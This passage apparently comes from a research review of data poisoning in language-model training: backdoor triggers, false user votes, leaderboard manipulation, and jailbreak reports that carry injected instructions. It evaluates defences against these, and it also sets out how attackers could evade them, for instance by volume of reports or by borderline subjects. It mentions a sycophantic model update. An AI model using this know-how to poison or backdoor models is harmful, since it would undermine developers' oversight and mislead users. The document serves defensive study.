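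Attacks that become public are also likely to be the ones with effects that many people notice. Microsoft learned about its printer problem because many customers called to complain. Ordinary users would see no effect from a backdoor that responds only to a secret word, and the attacker has good reason to keep quiet about it.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an attack of some kind has succeeded, and that a successful attack would become public with probability $d$. If no case has become public, the revised probability is

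$$\frac{0.2(1-d)}{0.2(1-d)+0.8}$$

The estimate falls from 20% to about 2% for an attack that would be exposed nine times out of ten, but only to about 18% for one that would be exposed one time in ten. The absence of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence against a filter that blocks every request in a common format, because customers would notice, but very weak evidence against a hidden backdoor.

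There may also have been fewer attempts on chatbots than the history of spam would suggest. Spammers profit when their mail gets through, and Taylor and colleagues noted that spammers regularly test whether it does. These tests can quickly show them which tricks work. Someone who upvotes a falsehood may have to wait for the next model to see any effect, may not know whether the developer used the votes, and can't easily tell a successful attack from an error the model would have made anyway. Cursor's short training cycle removes much of that wait, and insecure code could give an attacker a more direct way to profit.

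## Tests of defences

Spammers were able to vote their own mail out of junk folders on a large scale because they controlled more than a million accounts. The simplest defences therefore limit what each contributor can do. Other defences screen the data, change how the model learns from it, or test the finished model.

### Limits on each contributor

Suppose 100 false votes are enough to spread a claim. Without limits, one person could cast them in about half an hour. If the developer limits each account to one counted vote, the attacker needs 100 accounts, while a limit of five reduces that to 20. Identity checks, such as asking for a phone number or a payment card, raise the price of each account. These measures would stop a lone prankster but not a group that already has many accounts. The developer must apply the limit before removing users' IDs from the data.

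Per-worker limits also discard honest work when a few people do most of it. In Ganguli and colleagues' red-team data, about 50 workers wrote some 31,000 of the 38,961 attacks. A limit of 100 attacks per worker would have left at most about 12,800, a third of the data. A typical busy worker's share would have fallen only from 1.6% to about 0.8%, because the dataset would have shrunk too.

The website Chatbot Arena ranks language models by votes from visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that an attacker could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time. In simulations based on past votes, roughly a thousand false votes could change the rankings. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and its developers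 were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test that separates people from programs. The developers knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

Rate limits protect a ranking site better than they would protect an assistant. Moving the top model down to second place took 557 votes but about 35,000 queries, because the attacker had to wait for the site to pick that model. One account limited to 100 queries a day would need about 350 days. Someone rating an assistant always talks to the target model, and the random-choice prompts that Hillel and colleagues used make nearly every answer worth voting on. Under the same limit, one account could therefore cast 557 votes in less than six days.

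Rando and Tramèr's proposal to have one person write the prompt and another judge the answers should work much better against a backdoor. In the original experiments, the trigger worked because no honest examples contradicted it. If 5% of workers are dishonest and the developer pairs writers with judges at random, the trigger appears in 5% of the prompts. Only 5% of those reach a dishonest judge, so 0.25% of all comparisons have both the trigger and a false label. For each of these, honest judges correctly label 19 others that contain the trigger.

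Conspirators could defeat this rule only by making up a large share of the workforce or by influencing who judges which comparisons. The rule requires a second person to spend time on every comparison. It suits paid work better than ratings from ordinary users, because the user who asked a question is often the best judge of the answer.

### Telling helpers from trolls

In 2022, before most of the attacks on language models' feedback, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta studied how to separate honest from dishonest users. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, they trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages from labels supplied by about 20 simulated users, half of them trolls. An ordinary troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

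To find the trolls, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. They could then remove individual labels that differed from the classifier's predictions, remove everything from users whose labels differed too often, or do both. The table shows the final classifier's error rate in percent. A "gaslight troll" submits only unsafe messages in innocent-looking language and labels them all safe.

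| Method | Honest users only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4 | 31 | 21 |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5 | 19 | 31 |
| Remove suspicious users | 6 | 23 | 38 |
| Remove both | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| Remove every false label, using the true answers | 4 | 8 | 5 |

Looking at a user's whole record helped a great deal against ordinary trolls. Combined removal caught 83% of their false labels, although nearly half of what it removed was honest. The method failed against gaslight trolls because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same kind for the classifier to compare with theirs. Someone who votes for falsehoods about an obscure animal exploits the same lack of correct examples.

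Ju and colleagues then tested their approach on conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 527 messages from 81 conversations, and a method that considered each user's other messages again found the bad ones more accurately. This supports tracking users over time, but it is weaker evidence about false ratings, because the method was used to detect bad messages and the data contained no votes.

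Meta later trained a new model, BlenderBot 3x, on BlenderBot 3's public conversations and feedback. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that the new model did better in human evaluations, though problems remained. This suggests that public data can be worth cleaning.

Later researchers have tried to estimate how reliable each person is. Employers often test annotators with questions whose answers they know, or ask the same question twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that neither check suits ordinary users, who choose their own questions. They propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

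$$\tfrac12+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right)$$

where $\eta$ is 1 for a careful user and 0 for someone who clicks at random. With $\mu=0.7$, a careful user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a careless one 50%. The developer needs about 25 votes from a user before that difference stands clear of chance, so new accounts escape the test. Users also have to put up with a weaker model's answers.

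Cai and Li wanted to find careless users, but a hostile user could easily pass as attentive. Someone who votes honestly nine times out of ten and sabotages the tenth vote would pick the stronger model about 68% of the time, which would give them an apparent attentiveness of 0.9.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) compares several people's judgements of the same answers to estimate both how reliable each person is and which choice is right. This assumes that a right choice exists, but people can honestly disagree about harm or taste, and removing those who look unreliable changes what the model learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They regard much of the removed data as noise, but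 a developer who screens for saboteurs should expect side effects on that scale.

### Inspecting attack reports

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of protecting rapid response from jailbreaks that contain hidden instructions. In the first, a language model checked each report for an injection before the variant-writing step. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned reports and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. With 18 poisoned reports among 900, as in the main experiments, about two would get through and the developer would lose about 34 clean ones.

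The inspector did worse on some attacks, missing 24.1% of the poisoned reports that targeted programming tasks. An attacker could compensate for the reports it catches by sending more. To get 18 past the inspector, an attacker would need to send about 175 at the average miss rate, or about 75 if they targeted programming tasks. Each would need to contain a convincing jailbreak, and a run of flagged reports would be a sign of an attack.

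The inspecting model also tried to cut out the hidden instructions so that the developer could keep the rest of the report, but this mostly failed. It deleted everything in 35% of the correctly flagged reports and left pieces of the injection behind in another 56%. Discarding flagged reports is safer, and a developer with hundreds of examples loses little by doing so, but the loss is much greater when the flagged report is the only example of a new jailbreak.

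In the second test, the researchers replaced the variant writer with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to ignore injected instructions. When they repeated the attack on professional law, the share of harmless law questions that the filter blocked fell from 98% to 0%. A hardened writer has an advantage over an inspector because it only has to keep to its task and doesn't need to tell one hostile text from another.

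Huang and colleagues expect a specialised model to write worse variants than a leading general model. The loss of quality may be acceptable, because in experiments by Peng and colleagues, the choice of model mattered much less than having variants at all.

Huang and colleagues did not adapt their handwritten injections to either defence, so they call the results a lower bound on what attackers can do. They cite automated attacks that have beaten SecAlign and several detectors. In one cited study, attackers achieved over 90% success against defences whose reported scores were near-perfect. However, automated attacks usually need many attempts against the target or a good copy of it, and an outsider attacking a company's private pipeline would get little feedback on their attempts.

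Neither test included a check on the variants. The injected examples that made the filter block law questions were harmless, so a second model could reject them by checking whether each variant was still a dangerous request. This would also catch accidental failures, like the request for an emergency warning device that Peng and colleagues found. An attacker could then choose a subject near the border between harmless and dangerous requests, such as molecular biology, where the second model would make more mistakes.

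### Training that tolerates false labels

If false labels reach the training set, the learning method can limit their effect. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides earlier methods into those that rely on strong assumptions about the errors, such as labels flipping at a known rate, and those that prepare for the worst case and tend to be overcautious.

Methods that correct for random label errors have good guarantees. According to *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025), the shortfall in a model's performance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. Earlier work had proved only $1/n^{1/4}$, so halving the guaranteed shortfall now takes four times as much data instead of 16 times. But an attacker's errors aren't random, and they can be concentrated on prompts that contain a trigger. If 0.5%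 of all labels are false and all of those are on triggered prompts, the error rate for triggered prompts can be as high as 100%, and correcting for an error rate of 0.5% will hardly change what the model learns about them.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, address deliberate flips. They consider a simplified form of DPO in which a model scores each answer by multiplying its features by a set of weights. Flipping comparison $i$ then changes its contribution to each training step by a fixed amount,

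$$s_i=\beta\lVert v_i\rVert$$

where $v_i$ is the difference between the two answers' features. The developer can calculate this score before training without knowing which labels are false. If at most $K$ of the $N$ labels are false, the method removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

Yang, Xu and Lai prove that an attack can then shift the average training step, relative to training on all the honest data, by at most

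$$\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score and $\delta$ is the highest score among the comparisons that remain. The first term covers the harm from discarding honest data and the second covers the flips that survive. Without any defence, however, the worst attack could shift the step by at most $\sum s_{(j)}/N$, which is already part of the first term. This formula therefore can't show that trimming is safer than ordinary DPO. A tighter version of the bound might, but the developer would need the honest labels to calculate it.

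The toy case from the theory section, with five comparisons of short and long answers, shows how trimming can backfire. The smallest attack flipped comparison 4, which had the largest difference in length. A developer who expects one false label would remove that comparison and stop the attack. But when labelled honestly, comparison 4 was also the strongest evidence for short answers. Without it, flipping any of the first three comparisons is enough to make the model prefer long answers.

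In experiments on 160,000 comparisons, Yang, Xu and Lai flipped 30% of the labels and measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean data. When the flips hit the highest-scoring comparisons, trimming reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the most favourable case for trimming, because it removes exactly the comparisons the attacker changed. When the attack steered the model towards a chosen target, the distance was 0.130 with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and 0.118 with both the penalty and trimming.

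When attackers flipped a share smaller than 20% to 30%, the defence could do more harm than the attack. This is a serious limitation because the attacks by annotators mostly involved 5% of the data or less. The developer also has to guess $K$, and either loses the guarantee if the guess is too low or wastes honest data if it is too high. The main results are for simple models built on fixed text features, and the tests on small nonlinear models are only preliminary.

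### Removing the incentive to lie

Another approach is to combine people's preferences so that they have no reason to misreport them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest labeller can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the labeller exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

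Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that complete protection, meaning that no labeller can ever gain by lying, can leave the model $k$ times worse than the best possible one, where $k$ is the number of labellers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which implies that any rule that gives this protection must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options.

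The proposed rule therefore only limits how much a person can gain by lying. It fits a separate reward model to each labeller's judgements, then takes the median of each weight across labellers. Suppose five people's weights for citing sources are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. If the fifth person exaggerates by reporting 30, the mean jumps from 1.8 to 7.2 but the median stays at 2. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of examples each labeller judges.

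Taking the median of labellers' weights would be a strong defence against false claims about obscure subjects. Most people have no preference about an invented animal, so their weights would be zero, and so would the median. But the guarantee requires each labeller's examples to cover all the relevant features, and real users rate only a handful of answers on subjects they choose. If the developer takes the median only over users who voted on invented animals, the attacker could be the majority.

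In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) give more weight to workers whose earlier answers turned out to be correct. They prove that workers who want influence do best by reporting honestly. Over $T$ rounds, the total extra loss compared with always following the most accurate worker grows only as fast as $\sqrt T$, so the average extra loss per round falls towards zero.

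The rule depends on learning the truth afterwards. Hao and Duan's main example is traffic, where sensors in the road later show whether a route was congested. A developer could similarly run code to see whether it works, or check a claim about yesterday's share prices, but couldn't check which of two poems is better. The proof also concerns people who want influence for its own sake, whereas a saboteur could gain a high weight with hundreds of accurate reports and then use it to promote a false one.

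### Searching for hidden triggers

If poison gets through training, the developer can look for its effects in the finished model. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a contest to find the triggers in five assistants they had poisoned with Rando and Tramèr's method. For each assistant, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible.

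The organisers received 12 valid entries, scored on a scale from 0% (no effect) to 100% (the combined effect of the planted triggers). The best three scored 91%, 84% and 65%, while the bottom five scored below 25%. One entrant recovered one trigger exactly.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and training on a trigger shifts the numbers for the trigger's tokens. The best two entries used these shifts. The winning team compared the numbers across the five assistants and narrowed about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four assistants and 480 for the fifth. The third-placed team repeatedly altered and recombined promising strings, without comparing the assistants.

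These results are encouraging, but the conditions were easy. The organisers poisoned 25% of the data, five times the share that Rando and Tramèr needed, and told entrants that the triggers contained no spaces. Rando and colleagues also note that a defender would rarely have several matching models poisoned in different ways. A developer who retrains an existing assistant could compare its tokens before and after retraining, but the contest did not test this.

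Finding a harmful string doesn't prove that anyone planted it, because researchers can find such strings for clean models too. For one assistant, the winning team found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and had no token in common with it. An attacker can also evade a search for strings by using a broader trigger, like the angry moods that Dutta and colleagues used or the dates that Fu and colleagues used.

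### Narrow tests, staged release and rollback

Testing narrow groups of requests is a promising way to catch a filter that blocks one subject. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned filters blocked between 47% and 98% of questions on the targeted subject. A developer could test 20 harmless questions on each of 1,000 subjects and investigate any subject where the filter blocks three or more. If a clean filter blocks 1% of harmless questions, this would produce about one false alarm. The test would miss a filter that blocks 47% of questions on a subject less than one time in a thousand.

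Running 20,000 short questions through a filter takes little compute. Choosing the groups to test is harder, because an attacker can pick a company, a file format or a combination that isn't on the list. A poisoned example has to resemble what it targets, so the developer could sort the new training examples by topic and format and write harmless test questions for each group. The same method could expose a false claim spread through ratings, but it would miss a backdoor unless the test questions contained the trigger.

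Developers can release a new version to a small share of users first, which gives them another chance to notice a problem. In the earlier example of a product mentioned in one request in 200, poisoning raised a precise filter's block rate from 0.05% to 0.53%. If the developer sends the new version 10,000 harmless requests a day, it will block about 53 on the first day instead of 5. For a subject a hundred times rarer, the trial would include about one relevant question every two days, and the developer would probably see nothing. A staged release also doesn't help against a secret trigger, because the attacker can wait until the release is complete to use it. It doesn't help either if the developer measures success by the same votes that caused the problem, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update.

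Going back to the previous version is a good remedy for a poisoned assistant, but it works less well for a filter that was retrained to stop a known jailbreak, because the old version lets that jailbreak through again. The developer must also remove the poison from its stored data, or the next version may be poisoned too.

### Speed against checking

Each of these checks delays retraining, and speed is the main reason to retrain on attack reports. AdaptiveGuard, a self-updating filter by Yang and colleagues, skips manual review of new attacks so that it can adapt quickly.

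For attack reports, the conflict is probably milder than the three-way dilemma that Huang and colleagues describe.

 

A report has the most influence when it is the only example of a new jailbreak, and a person can read that one report in five minutes. Reading 900 reports would take about 75 hours, but each would have much less influence. Anthropic's process also leaves some time for checks, since deploying a retrained classifier could take days.

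A full day's review would be harder to accept. Anthropic's safety case allows a highly effective universal jailbreak to be public for at most one day in every five to ten. If a new one appeared every ten days, the review could use up the full allowance under the stricter limit of one day in ten. A developer could use a temporary fixed rule during the review, as Google does for urgent threats, and retrain on the report once somebody has checked it.

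By contrast, no single rating is urgent, but there are far too many for people to read. At 20 seconds each, 10 million ratings would keep about 28 people busy for a year. Reading a small random sample would miss nearly all of an attacker's votes. Automatic checks are the only practical option at that scale. A developer that retrains every few weeks has time to run slow checks, but with Cursor's five-hour cycle, a one-day check would delay each version by almost five cycles.

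Automatic checks between model versions can also block learning from clean data. Hu and Duan propose comparing each update with the previous one and rejecting suspicious ones. A large change may come from a poisoned batch or from a clean batch that corrects earlier poison, so their method uses two consecutive updates to cancel out the influence of older ones. When the method flags an update, the model learns nothing from that batch. An attacker who could trigger false alarms could therefore keep a model from improving without planting anything in it.

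### Is existing curation enough?

Large developers' models may already be hard to poison. They are trained on several reward signals, and users' votes are only one of these. Google has trained reviewers who write better answers instead of simply accepting users' verdicts. Submitting a jailbreak through Anthropic's bounty takes considerable skill. When Sanderson and colleagues kept the fine-tuning data clean, poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect under PPO.

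Combining users' votes with a trusted reward model can be a strong defence. Suppose votes make up 10% of the total reward and the trusted model's score makes up 90%. If attackers raise the vote-based score of a false answer by two points, its total reward rises by 0.2. If the trusted model scores the false answer one point lower than the true one, that subtracts 0.9, and the assistant still learns to tell the truth.

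The protection disappears if the trusted model can't tell the two answers apart, because the votes then determine the result, however small their weight. This failure is likely for an invented animal or a little-known company, and much less likely for a popular subject. Reviewers can also miss false claims, since they read only a sample of chats and may not know that an obscure claim is false.

Hillel and colleagues reply that their attack worked despite ordinary feedback in the training data. They also call the false votes "protocol-compliant", meaning that the votes break none of the service's rules, so a system looking for forbidden behaviour would not detect them. Most curation aims to remove poor or harmful material, not well-written falsehoods. But their experiments had no second reward signal, no reviewers and no limits on accounts, so they are stronger evidence of what happens without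 curation than of curation failing.

The case for relying on existing curation is weaker for attack reports. A language model may turn one report into many training examples before any person sees it, and even Google's practice of reproducing each attack wouldn't reliably reveal a hidden injection. A company could measure its exposure by sending marked, harmless test reports and false votes through its normal channels and counting how many reach the training set.
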